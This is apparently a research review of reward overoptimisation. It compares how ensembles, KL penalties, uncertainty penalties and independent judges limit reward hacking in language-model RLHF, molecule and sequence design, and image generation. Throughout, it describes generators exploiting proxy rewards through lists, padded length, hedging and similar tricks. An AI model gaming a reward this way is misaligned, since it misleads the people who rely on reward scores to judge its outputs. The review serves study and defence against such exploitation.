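Running five separate reward models takes a lot of compute, so Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tried three linear heads on a single shared network. They trained the shared network along with the heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The generator and the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. All came from the OPT family of language models.

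With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell during training. Training with the three heads largely avoided the fall and ended with a gold score close to that from three separate reward models, averaged over three training runs.

Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between ensembles of three and four members, and little difference between four and five. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless used three, because they took earlier work to show no benefit from a fourth or fifth. The ensemble that the shared network matched was therefore probably too small. The shared network may not match a larger one, since heads that receive the same embedding have less scope to differ.

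### Later studies with gold reward models

These early experiments used generators with little more than a billion parameters. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a generator with 7 billion parameters, using a gold model with 8 billion and proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion. They tested ensembles of four proxies, using either the minimum reward or a variance penalty, and most of these runs still overoptimised. They tested the KL penalty as a separate baseline, so their result seems consistent with the earlier finding that an ensemble also needs some KL penalty.

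The paper's own method checks whether the reward model's training data cover an answer. To do this, the reward model also learns to predict the next token in those data. If the generator chooses a token that would almost never appear at that point in the data, training gives that choice the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other choices unchanged. With this method, the gold score kept rising at all three proxy sizes.

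Gao and colleagues had proposed, but not tested, that exploitation happens mainly on unfamiliar outputs. Dai and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence for this explanation. They collected answers generated during training and paired each with an answer from the original generator. When the data supported every token in the answer from training, the proxy and the gold model agreed on which of the pair was better 76% of the time. When at least one token was unsupported, they agreed 58% of the time, not far above chance.

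In the runs that overoptimised, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply. This alone would be weak evidence that they caused the fall in gold score, since many things change during training, but the evidence is stronger because the method that kept the number low also prevented the fall. The method also steers the generator away from good answers that are unlike the training data, a drawback that the gold score may not reflect.

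Disagreement between reward models may be useful only for outputs far from their training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared two proxy reward models with 8 billion parameters against a gold model with 70 billion. The correlation between the proxies' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on answers from a generator not yet trained on any reward, and −0.70 on answers from a generator trained to find cases where the proxies disagreed.

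A penalty proportional to disagreement would therefore add noise to the reward for ordinary answers, as Bukharin and colleagues point out. This would be a reason to penalise disagreement only above a threshold. However, the stronger correlation may not apply to ordinary reward training, because Bukharin and colleagues had rewarded the second generator for answers that one of the proxies scored low.

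Coste and colleagues had left open whether ensembles still help when developers keep collecting labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using the same gold model and a 410-million-parameter generator. In each of four rounds, the latest generator answered 1,000 instructions and the gold model compared the answers. A new proxy then learned from these labels. In the most reliable version, the generator restarted from its original state before training again.

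Wolf and colleagues either trained one proxy on the pooled comparisons from every round or kept each round's proxy and combined the proxies' scores. With proxies of 70 million parameters, pooling worked best, and averaging the old and new proxies was no better than using the newest one alone. Averaging may not have helped because the first proxy was not trained on the later generators' outputs, so its mistakes about them carried over into the average. With proxies of 160 million parameters, taking either the mean or the minimum of the scores worked almost as well as pooling by the fourth round.

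New labels helped under every method. The gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats in the first round but no longer did by the fourth. But progress slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained. Generators that continued from an overoptimised state often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

### Keeping molecules where predictors are reliable

In molecule design, the proxy is a model that predicts a property from a molecule's structure. It can be badly wrong about molecules unlike those in its training data, just as a reward model can be about unfamiliar text. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called DyRAMO, which it applies to candidate cancer drugs that block a protein called EGFR. Each candidate also had to resist breakdown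 by the body and pass through cell membranes, so the task required three predictors, each with its own training data.

The method measures a predictor's reliability by the similarity between the candidate and the closest molecule in that predictor's training data. This is the Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. The reward is

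- the weighted geometric mean of the three property scores, if the candidate reaches the required similarity for every predictor
- zero otherwise

Uncertainty therefore acts as a severe penalty, since a candidate just outside the trusted region loses its whole reward. Inside the region, the similarity does not affect the reward.

The three thresholds are hard to choose because no molecule may meet all of them if they are too strict, and the generator can exploit the predictors if they are too loose. DyRAMO picks a set of thresholds, runs the generator, and scores the result by multiplying a measure of the thresholds' strictness by the average reward of the best 10% of molecules. A search algorithm then proposes the next set. After 40 attempts per run, DyRAMO selected thresholds of 0.66 for activity against EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability.

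Without thresholds, the predicted properties also improved, but the molecules looked little like the training data or known EGFR drugs. Yoshizawa and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. They did not measure the properties of these molecules, so they observed a warning sign of exploitation rather than a fall in the true reward.

Their best evidence about true quality comes from rediscovered drugs. They removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, and the generator still proposed one of them, gefitinib. In a harder test, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three datasets, and the generator reproduced several known inhibitors from among them. Existing laboratory measurements showed that these inhibitors were potent, halving EGFR's activity at concentrations of roughly 10 to 100 nanomolar.

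This confirms that the trusted region contains some good molecules, but not that most of the new candidates in it are good. Yoshizawa and colleagues ran no new laboratory tests. The generator was also trained on 224,153 molecules from the public ChEMBL database, and these may have included the drugs it later "rediscovered".

Similarity can also be a misleading guide to reliability. Chemists use the term "activity cliff" for a pair of molecules that are almost identical in structure but very different in activity. If a candidate were the less active of such a pair, it would pass the similarity test while the predictor overrated it. Adding objectives creates a separate problem. When Yoshizawa and colleagues increased the number of properties from three to thirteen, they had to accept low thresholds for most of them.

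### A bonus for uncertainty in sequence design

Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, gave uncertainty the opposite sign. They trained five predictors of a sequence's usefulness and rewarded the generator with

mean prediction + 0.1 · (standard deviation of the predictions)

The generator, a flow network, sampled sequences in proportion to the cube of this reward, so the method combined an uncertainty bonus with a diversity objective. An uncertainty bonus is suitable when the designer can test the proposed sequences and retrain the predictors.

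The experiments compared the method with several others, including conservative objective models (COMs), which start from known sequences and improve them using a predictor trained to be cautious. The scores below are true rewards, either simulated or measured, on scales where values near 1 are good. Diversity is the average distance between the selected sequences.

| Task | Source of the truth | Rounds of new labels | Score: bonus | Score: COMs | Diversity: bonus | Diversity: COMs |
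|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides that kill microbes | A classifier trained on separate data | 10 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 22.3 | 19.4 |
| DNA sequences of eight letters | Measurements of every possible sequence | 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Fluorescent proteins | A neural network | 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 21.6 | 8.6 |

On the peptide task, removing the uncertainty bonus lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.91 and diversity from 22.3 to 16.4. This was the only task in which the designer could learn from the uncertain candidates in later rounds. On the DNA task, removing the bonus lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.81, which is within the margin of error. That task used a single batch, so the predictors could not learn from the results.

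The DNA task has the most reliable ground truth of the three, because every candidate's true reward is a laboratory measurement. Its results also show that diversity can be a misleading measure of a method's quality. Of the nine methods tested, the one with the most diverse sequences had the lowest score, 0.40.

The generator clearly failed on the protein task. All the starting data were variants of one protein, and the predictors were trained on 5,000 of them with middling fluorescence. Jain and colleagues explain that a predictor trained on such a narrow set can have false peaks, where it predicts high fluorescence and there is none. Their generator's proteins were more diverse than any other method's but scored 0.05. This is exploitation without mode collapse in a real design problem. These are the corrected figures, because the paper's original results for this task contained errors.

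This comparison does not establish that the bonus caused the low score. A reinforcement-learning method also scored 0.05, and the bonus had a small weight. The three methods that scored above 0.7 all stayed much closer to the known sequences. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) argues that exploration in this setting needs to be conservative because the reward model is inaccurate. The true reward is also somewhat uncertain, because the neural network that graded the proteins had to extrapolate for those far from any known variant.

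### What a gold model leaves out

The main advantage of a simulated true reward is that it can grade a very large number of answers. For best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in total. They needed that many scores to see where the gold score peaked and how the peak moved when they changed the penalty.

However, the proxies learn from the gold model's own labels, so they err only by failing to copy it, because they are too small, have too little data or learn from randomly reversed labels. Real raters can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, which every member of an ensemble would learn. Leaving out such shared errors probably makes ensembles look better than they are. For the same reason, the ensembles' failure in Dai and colleagues' experiments is more informative than a success would have been. Dai and colleagues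 acknowledge that human preferences are more variable than a model's.

A gold model from the same family as the proxies, as in the work by Ahmed and colleagues, may also share their blind spots because of similar pretraining. If the gold model in the three-output example also gave the exploit E a score of 1.0, the measured true reward at β = 0.02 would be 0.98 instead of 0.14, and the experiment would appear to be a complete success.

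Sample answers published by Coste and colleagues suggest that a gold score can miss factual errors. The question was which airport is closest to Seattle. After reinforcement learning on a single proxy, the generator repeated several times that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub, which is a typical sign of overoptimisation, and said the airport was 10 miles from the city. With the variance penalty, the answer was better written but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south, so the repetitive answer gave the more accurate distance. One example proves little about accuracy in general, but a higher gold score is not evidence of fewer factual errors unless the gold model can detect them.

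The choice of gold model can also affect the result. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges that came from different model families and were not part of their ensembles. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the GSM8K mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the choice of judge as gold model could easily have changed an experimenter's conclusion.

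Exact answers avoid this problem, but only some tasks have them. Comparing defences this way also requires a generator that succeeds often enough for differences between them to show. In the GSM8K test by Afrin and Shihab, only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct solution among the candidates, and the best selection rule chose a correct solution for only four more problems than the worst.

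## Language-model experiments with real reward models and independent judges

A gold model cannot reproduce the biases that human raters share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) included those biases in *Helping or Herding?* by training reward models on real human comparisons. But the true reward is then unknown, so the results depend on which judge scores the generator's outputs.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

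Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of web text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models built on different pretrained copies. A fine-tune ensemble combines five built on the same pretrained copy, like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues.

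This design tests Gleave and Irving's 2022 suspicion that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are too alike for their disagreement to be a good guide to error. They had found that ensemble disagreement was only weakly related to error. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each copy stays close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the copies close to each other. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. They also noted that ensemble disagreement had helped choose what to label in about three quarters of an earlier set of robotics and Atari tasks, where the reward models did not start from a shared pretrained network.

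The experiments covered three tasks:

- summarising Reddit posts
- continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant
- summarising news articles without contradicting them

The reward models for the first two were trained on human comparisons, while the reward for news came from a classifier trained to recognise whether one text follows from another.

On held-out data, the 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. At 3 billion parameters, those for Reddit summaries agreed with raters 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. The next table shows how other models of the same size scored the summary that one model picked as the best of 64.

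| Who scored the summary | Average score, no selection | Score, best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that selected it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Reward models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Reward models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Reward models with different pretraining confirmed only 76% of the gain, while those with the same pretraining confirmed 89%. The gap was about as large for the smaller reward models. Two models with different pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining.

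During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the generator's outputs diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Disagreement among the models therefore gives some warning of exploitation, and ensembles whose members were pretrained differently detect more of it.

### What the ensembles gained

Eisenstein and colleagues combined five scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus one standard deviation. To align the zero points, they used the same kind of centring term as *RewardUQ*. Their main judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge scored the selected output above one from the initial generator. These are the results for best-of-n sampling with 3-billion-parameter reward models:

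| Reward | Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Assistant answers, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Averaging the reward models produced all of the improvement, and subtracting a penalty for their disagreement slightly reduced it. The penalty did help slightly with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, where it raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. Coste and colleagues had also found that averaging accounted for most of the benefit in best-of-n sampling.

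Reinforcement learning moves the generator much further from its starting point. The next table gives the T5 judge's average score for assistant answers when β, the weight of the KL penalty, was halved from 0.05 to 0.025. Both ensembles use the mean.

| Size of each reward model | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.03 → −0.35 | 1.50 → 0.04 | 1.75 → 1.22 |
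| 770 million | 1.83 → 1.51 | 2.09 → 2.20 | 2.10 → 2.29 |
| 3 billion | 2.02 → 2.32 | 2.15 → 2.48 | 2.20 → 2.55 |

A falling score means the generator has overoptimised, because a weaker penalty let it gain more proxy reward while the judge rated its answers worse. Both ensembles prevented the fall for the middle-sized reward models. For the smallest, only the pretrain ensemble reduced it, while the fine-tune ensemble started higher than the single model but fell about as far. Varied pretraining helped far more than subtracting the standard deviation. For the smallest models at β = 0.025, the subtraction raised the fine-tune ensemble's result from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64.

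These results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, who stopped the fall completely by adding a light KL penalty to an ensemble, although Eisenstein and colleagues used a KL penalty in every run. Two likely reasons are that human raters share a bias and that Eisenstein and colleagues trained each generator roughly to convergence, which gave exploits more opportunity to emerge. The values of β in the two studies are not directly comparable because the reward scales differ.

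### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained generators' outputs by hand and found five changes that a pretrain ensemble had not prevented. Using reward models with 770 million parameters, they measured each change in generators trained on the ensemble's mean score and in generators trained on a single member's score.

- Assistant answers in the form of a list rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
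- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from its post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out more of the numbers.

The generators trained on single members mostly changed in the same way, except that lists reached about 50% for only three of the five members. A rule that gave more weight to the other two might have limited the lists, but the published curves cover only the mean.

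All five measurements are indirect signs of exploitation, since a list or a longer summary can be an improvement. The news summaries come closest to a clear loss of quality, because readers usually want the numbers. But a short summary without numbers is less likely to contradict the article, so the classifiers may have measured that property correctly. If so, the problem would be that the reward ignores how informative a summary is, which no ensemble of such classifiers could correct. This may be why ensembles helped little on the news task.

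The lists may also have arisen without any large error. At the KL-penalised optimum, an extra reward of b for lists multiplies their odds by exp(b/β). If the initial generator wrote lists 8% of the time, reaching 50% would require multiplying the odds by 11.5. At this experiment's β of 0.05, that takes an extra reward of only 0.12, which on the Bradley–Terry scale corresponds to raters choosing the list 53% of the time. If raters really had this slight preference, lists would make up about 8.4% of preferred answers and 7.6% of rejected ones, and both could be described as "roughly 8%".

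The reward models may therefore have agreed because they had all learned a weak but genuine preference, which optimisation then amplified. In that case, an uncertainty penalty would be the wrong remedy, and the lists would be more like the loss of variety that diversity objectives address. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish this explanation from a shared error.

### Why disagreement can vanish far from the training data

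When ensemble members share an error, their disagreement can be much smaller than the error. Suppose the summaries in the training data are 20 to 40 words long, and raters slightly prefer the longer ones. Five reward models learn to add about 0.05 to the score per word, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between them. The generator then starts writing 80-word summaries. The models extrapolate and score these an average of 2.0 higher than 40-word summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If raters see no benefit beyond 40 words, the shared error is ten times the disagreement, and subtracting one standard deviation still leaves an undeserved bonus of 1.8.

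Disagreement between classifiers can almost disappear when the reward is a probability. If five classifiers give a text internal scores that span two units and are centred on 0, their probabilities run from 27% to 73%. If the scores are centred on 5 instead, the probabilities run only from 98.2% to 99.8%, even when the text is too unfamiliar to justify this confidence.

Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. Ensembles tend to give useful uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad outputs but to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. The researchers expect the same weakness in Monte Carlo dropout, which also does not measure an output's distance from the training data.

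Afrin and Shihab connect shared errors to the amount of searching. Apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the expected amount by which best-of-K selection overrates its chosen answer is at most

√(2v · log K)

where v is the variance of the ensemble's average error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If each of four reward models has an error variance of 1 and K is 64, this limit is 1.44 when their errors are independent. It is 2.35 when the four are worth only 1.5 independent models, as Afrin and Shihab estimated for one real ensemble. A single model's limit is 2.88, so correlation removes almost two thirds of the improvement that independence would have brought.

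Adding ensemble members with the same bias does not help, as the theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward curve was smoother with several evaluators than with one, but the generator collapsed late in training in both cases.

### Penalising unusual answers

Yu and colleagues (2026) penalise answers for being unusual, instead of measuring how much several reward models disagree about them, so their method needs only one reward model. The penalty is the error of a small network that predicts the reward model's features. This network trains on the generator's own answers to ordinary questions, so the method needs no extra labels.

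The generator was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and the main reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. Besides the large improvement on GSM8K, the method improved accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems on which the predictor had not trained. Selecting the best of 512 answers by reward alone gave an accuracy of 8.5%. Subtracting the penalty from the reward raised this to 10.1%, and using the penalty alone raised it to 11.9%.

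Predictors that reproduced the features more accurately were worse at detecting unusual answers. The full-sized predictors had about half the error of the lightweight ones, but final accuracy on GSM8K was 78% to 80% with the full-sized predictors, compared with 81% to 82% with the lightweight ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a very capable predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so those answers no longer stand out.

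In one GSM8K example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a verbose, step-by-step but incorrect answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also did not put its final number after the marker the prompt required. They observe that most answers to easy problems contain the correct number but some use the wrong format, and that the penalty filters out the wrongly formatted ones. Part of the gain on GSM8K therefore probably comes from enforcing the format, which is useful but much easier than recognising bad reasoning.

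The experiments do not test list-formatted answers, longer summaries or missing numbers. They score only the final answer and do not train the generator. Best-of-512 sampling moves the output distribution by at most about 5.2 nats, far less than reinforcement learning often does.

This penalty might not have stopped the lists, because it scores one answer at a time and a list is not unusual if 8% of ordinary answers are lists. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, lists became more frequent. A KL penalty does respond to a change in frequency, but a rise from 8% to 50% can add as little as 0.61 nats of divergence, which reduces the reward by only 0.03 at β = 0.05. The penalty on unusual answers is more likely to prevent summaries of twice the normal length, provided that few ordinary summaries are that long.

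### Using interval width during training

Pan and colleagues propose to use uncertainty while training the generator. They convert the width of their quantile model's interval into a noise variance Nᵢ for answer i. They then estimate the real variation in quality within a GRPO group, S, by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards. The new advantage is

[S / (S + Nᵢ)] · (rᵢ − group mean) / √S

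The first factor is close to 1 for a reliable reward and close to 0 for an unreliable one.

The paper illustrates the problem with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A wordy answer full of bold type and buzzwords gets a reward of 20, while a good, concise answer gets 8. The group mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the wordy answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. If the noise variance is 100 for the wordy answer and 1 for each of the others, the new formula gives the wordy answer +0.40 and the good one −0.22. The exploit loses most of its influence, but training now discourages the good answer more than before, because the group mean still includes the full reward of 20. A weighted mean would avoid this.

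The conversion from width to variance also appears to make the noise variance four times too large. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but a normal distribution's 90% interval is twice 1.645 standard deviations wide. If the average noise exceeds the variance of the group's rewards, the method sets S to a small constant and the group has almost no effect on training.

Pan and colleagues used an existing Llama 3 reward model with a new output head, and three datasets that contain numerical ratings. For each method, they kept the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explained.

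| Dataset | Random half, ordinary reward model | Ensemble | Quantile method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.985 |

The quantile method also did better than every other method tested, though its margin over the best of them was only about 0.02 on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A high R² on the selected half can come from more accurate predictions as well as from a better choice of answers. The results table doesn't include scores for the full test sets, which would help separate these two causes.

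Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only reward prediction on fixed datasets. They leave training a generator to future work. Their results therefore provide no evidence about lists, length or missing numbers, and the wordy answer is only an illustration.

### Treating small differences as ties

If a reward difference of 0.12 can turn half of a generator's answers into lists, it may help to ignore small differences. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many prompts have several equally good answers, and that reward models give those answers different scores. One example prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who did not win, received −18.8.

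The method runs the reward model four times with 2% dropout and uses the variation to estimate the probability that two answers' rewards are within a distance Δ of each other. It then clusters the answers so that this probability is high enough for every pair in a cluster. Each cluster gets a whole-number reward based on its rank, so answers in the same cluster are tied.

On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, Skywork V1 ranked a correct answer clearly above an incorrect one 99.2% of the time but gave two equally good answers nearly equal scores only 42.4% of the time. Clustering changed these figures to 97.4% and 52.5%. For another reward model, GRM, clustering raised the second figure from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowered the first from 97.0% to 82.6%. Simply averaging the four dropout runs brought no improvement.

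Viswanathan and colleagues also tested an exploit similar to the stylistic ones found by Eisenstein and colleagues. They trained a reward model on comparisons that mostly favoured answers that followed the prompt's instructions, but 10% or 20% of the comparisons favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A program could check whether the instructions had been followed, which provided a true reward for the main goal. With 20% hedging comparisons, a generator trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and followed instructions less well as training continued. A generator trained on clustered scores hedged much less and maintained its accuracy at following instructions. This is direct evidence that clustering scores can reduce one kind of exploitation, though the researchers had planted the flaw themselves.

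They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of four existing reward models. They measured accuracy on three benchmarks at two strengths of the KL penalty, with three runs per setting. Of the 24 comparisons, 10 improved by more than one standard deviation and none worsened by that much, though one standard deviation is a loose threshold with only three runs. In one comparison counted as unchanged, average accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run with clustered scores collapsed.

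Some of the gains meant only that training did less harm to the original generator, which scored 47.2% on these mathematics problems. With the weaker KL penalty, training on GRM's raw scores lowered this to 39.5%, while training on clustered scores lowered it only to 45.9%.

The supporting theory assumes that reward errors are smaller than real differences in quality, which is false for a serious exploit. In the earlier GRPO group of one E, four As and three Bs, treating E, A and B as tied would make every advantage zero and stop the exploit from spreading. But if Δ is just small enough to separate E from A and B, which stay tied, E's advantage rises from +2.3 to +2.6. A's falls from +0.1 to −0.4, so training now discourages a good output that it had slightly encouraged. B's rises from −0.9 to −0.4.

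Unexpectedly, greater uncertainty also makes the clustering rule more likely to treat two answers as different. Suppose two answers have the same average reward, Δ is 10, and the rule requires a probability of 80%. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 5, the probability that they lie within Δ is 95%, so the answers can be tied. If the standard deviation is 20, the probability is only 38%, and the rule keeps them apart. The rule therefore removes differences that are small compared with a fixed threshold, rather than those that the reward model has too little evidence to support.

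Viswanathan and colleagues did not measure lists, summary length or missing numbers. Ties should remove a slight preference for lists, but they would not remove a large bonus for extra length.

### What a judge can reveal

Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that their T5 judge might share errors with the reward models, because it was trained on the same comparisons. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a large language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, as a second judge. They gave PaLM 2 one output from the trained generator and one from the initial generator, and it chose the better one. To reduce the effect of the order in which the outputs appeared, they sampled eight verdicts for each order and took the majority.

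Both judges favoured ensembles over single reward models. In best-of-64 sampling of Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 also rated pretrain ensembles significantly higher than fine-tune ensembles, but the difference was not significant for assistant answers.

The two judges' ratings differed more for reinforcement learning. For the largest reward models, the T5 judge's scores mostly kept rising as the KL penalty weakened. Win rates as judged by PaLM 2 fell as the generators moved further from their starting point. A developer relying on the T5 judge would have kept training after the outputs had begun to get worse by PaLM 2's standard.

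A judge can hide exploitation in this way because optimisation raises every feature that the reward model overrates, and a judge that overrates the same features scores the error as an improvement. The scores for the best of 64 summaries show this effect at small scale, since reward models that shared the selecting model's pretraining gave scores that reproduced more of its apparent gain. Those with different pretraining reproduced 76% of it, but they were trained on the same comparisons, so the true gain may have been smaller.

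A similar problem remains when the reward models differ only in the comparisons used to train them. Eisenstein and colleagues describe how Bai and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model to guide the generator and another, on separate comparisons, to measure the result. The two models' estimates diverged as the generator changed, but both were pretrained on the same data, so the gap may understate the exploitation.

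PaLM 2 was more independent, though not completely. The assistant generator was a small PaLM 2 model, and Afrin and Shihab point to evidence that language models favour their own outputs. Both answers came from versions of the same generator, so a general preference for PaLM 2's writing would largely cancel out. But training had made lists more common, so a preference for lists would still affect the comparison.

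A fall in the win rate assigned by an independent judge is more informative than a rise. If the win rate falls while the proxy reward rises, the generator is probably exploiting the reward model. If both rise, the outputs may have improved, or the judge may give high scores to the same superficial features as the reward model.

Afrin and Shihab show how researchers could use two judges to separate the judges' errors from an ensemble's. They would measure the ensemble's error against each judge, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements. If the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, this covariance equals the variance of the ensemble's error. In a simulation, the estimate was within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625, while using one judge inflated the estimate by the variance of that judge's noise.

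The independence condition is hard to meet with two language models, so Afrin and Shihab recommend judges that work in different ways, such as a learned judge and an exact check of the answer. The method also needs a lot of data. With 80 GSM8K prompts, the guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error was too loose to be useful. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

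Simple counts can reveal changes that raise both judges' scores. Measuring length or the share of outputs formatted as lists requires no judgement of quality, and a sharp departure from the preference data shows people where to look. However, someone must first think of the feature to count, and people must still decide whether the change is an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues found their five examples by reading outputs, but they did not ask human raters to compare the trained generators with the initial ones.

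## Image-generation experiments that use reward uncertainty

The main methods for images estimate uncertainty by comparing an image's scores for different prompts, two images generated from the same prompt, or the outputs of existing scorers that measure different qualities. They do not train an ensemble of similar reward models.

In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim and colleagues (2024) scored each image against its own prompt and against contrasting prompts. An image that scores about as well for the contrasting prompts earns a lower reward, because similar scores indicate low confidence that the image matches its own prompt. This should work against exploits that raise the score regardless of the prompt, such as vivid colours. It would not stop the exploit that Black and colleagues observed, in which the generator wrote the requested number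 into the picture, because the written number raises the score only for prompts that request that number.

### Comparing two versions of the same picture

*Ctrl-U* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies image generators that follow a layout as well as a text prompt. The layout may be a segmentation mask (which labels each pixel as wall, floor, bed and so on), a set of edges or a depth map. The reward model predicts the layout from the generated picture, and the generator is trained to reduce the mismatch between the predicted and requested layouts. The reward model makes mistakes even on generated pictures that follow the layout, and training on those mistakes pushes the generator in the wrong direction.

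The method proceeds in three steps:

- It adds two different amounts of noise to a training image and has the generator reconstruct the image from each, with the same prompt and layout.
- It applies the reward model to both reconstructions. For segmentation, the uncertainty U at each pixel is the KL divergence between the two sets of predicted label probabilities. For edges and depth, it is the absolute difference between the two predictions.
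- It replaces the layout error L at each pixel with L · exp(−U) + λU, where λ is a fixed weight.

Suppose a pixel should be wall and the only alternative is floor. The reward model gives wall a probability of 95% in the first reconstruction and 20% in the second. The layout errors, measured as −log of the probability of wall, are 0.05 and 1.61. The uncertainties are 1.34 and 1.91, so the first term of the new loss is 0.01 for the first reconstruction and 0.24 for the second. The new loss therefore reduces the contribution of the larger error, which may be the reward model's mistake, by 85%.

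The λU term discourages disagreement between the reconstructions, because the generator could otherwise reduce its loss by making them differ. Some of this incentive remains, since for a fixed L greater than λ the new loss is lowest at U = log(L/λ) rather than at zero. Zhang and colleagues also switch off the reward loss when the added noise is heavy, because the two reconstructions would then differ too much for a useful comparison.

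Zhang and colleagues' estimate, U, needs only one reward model, but it doesn't separate disagreement caused by an unstable reward model from disagreement that arises because the second picture really has floor where the first has wall. If the reward model makes the same confident mistake on both pictures, U is close to zero and the mistake keeps its full weight. They report better control and image quality on five benchmarks, but those results are more relevant to noisy guidance than to a generator that has learned to exploit a reward.

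### How GARDO chooses which images to penalise

GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization), which He and colleagues published in December 2025, is a training method that combines uncertainty estimation with a diversity objective. Applying a KL penalty to every image slows training, so GARDO applies it only to images whose rewards look suspicious.

The generator trains on one proxy reward. Two other scorers help decide which rewards to trust: Aesthetic, which predicts how attractive a picture is, and ImageReward, which predicts human preferences. GARDO converts each score into a win rate, the share of other images in the batch that the image beats. The uncertainty of an image is

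U = win rate under the proxy − average win rate under the two other scorers

Here are three invented images from a batch of 24:

| | Beaten on the proxy | Beaten on Aesthetic | Beaten on ImageReward | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects, ruined background | 22 of 23 | 5 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 0.70 |
| Correct objects, good picture | 20 of 23 | 18 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 0.13 |
| Attractive picture, wrong objects | 4 of 23 | 20 of 23 | 18 of 23 | −0.65 |

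GARDO initially penalises the 10% of images with the highest U, which would be two or three of these 24. The first image would probably be among them, but the third would not, because the proxy already gives it a low score.

Win rates avoid the problem of incompatible scales, but they measure an image only relative to the rest of its batch. If every image has the same ruined background, the ranking does not reflect the fault. If half the images have it, the gate can penalise only a few of them. If no image has a serious fault, the gate still penalises a tenth of the batch.

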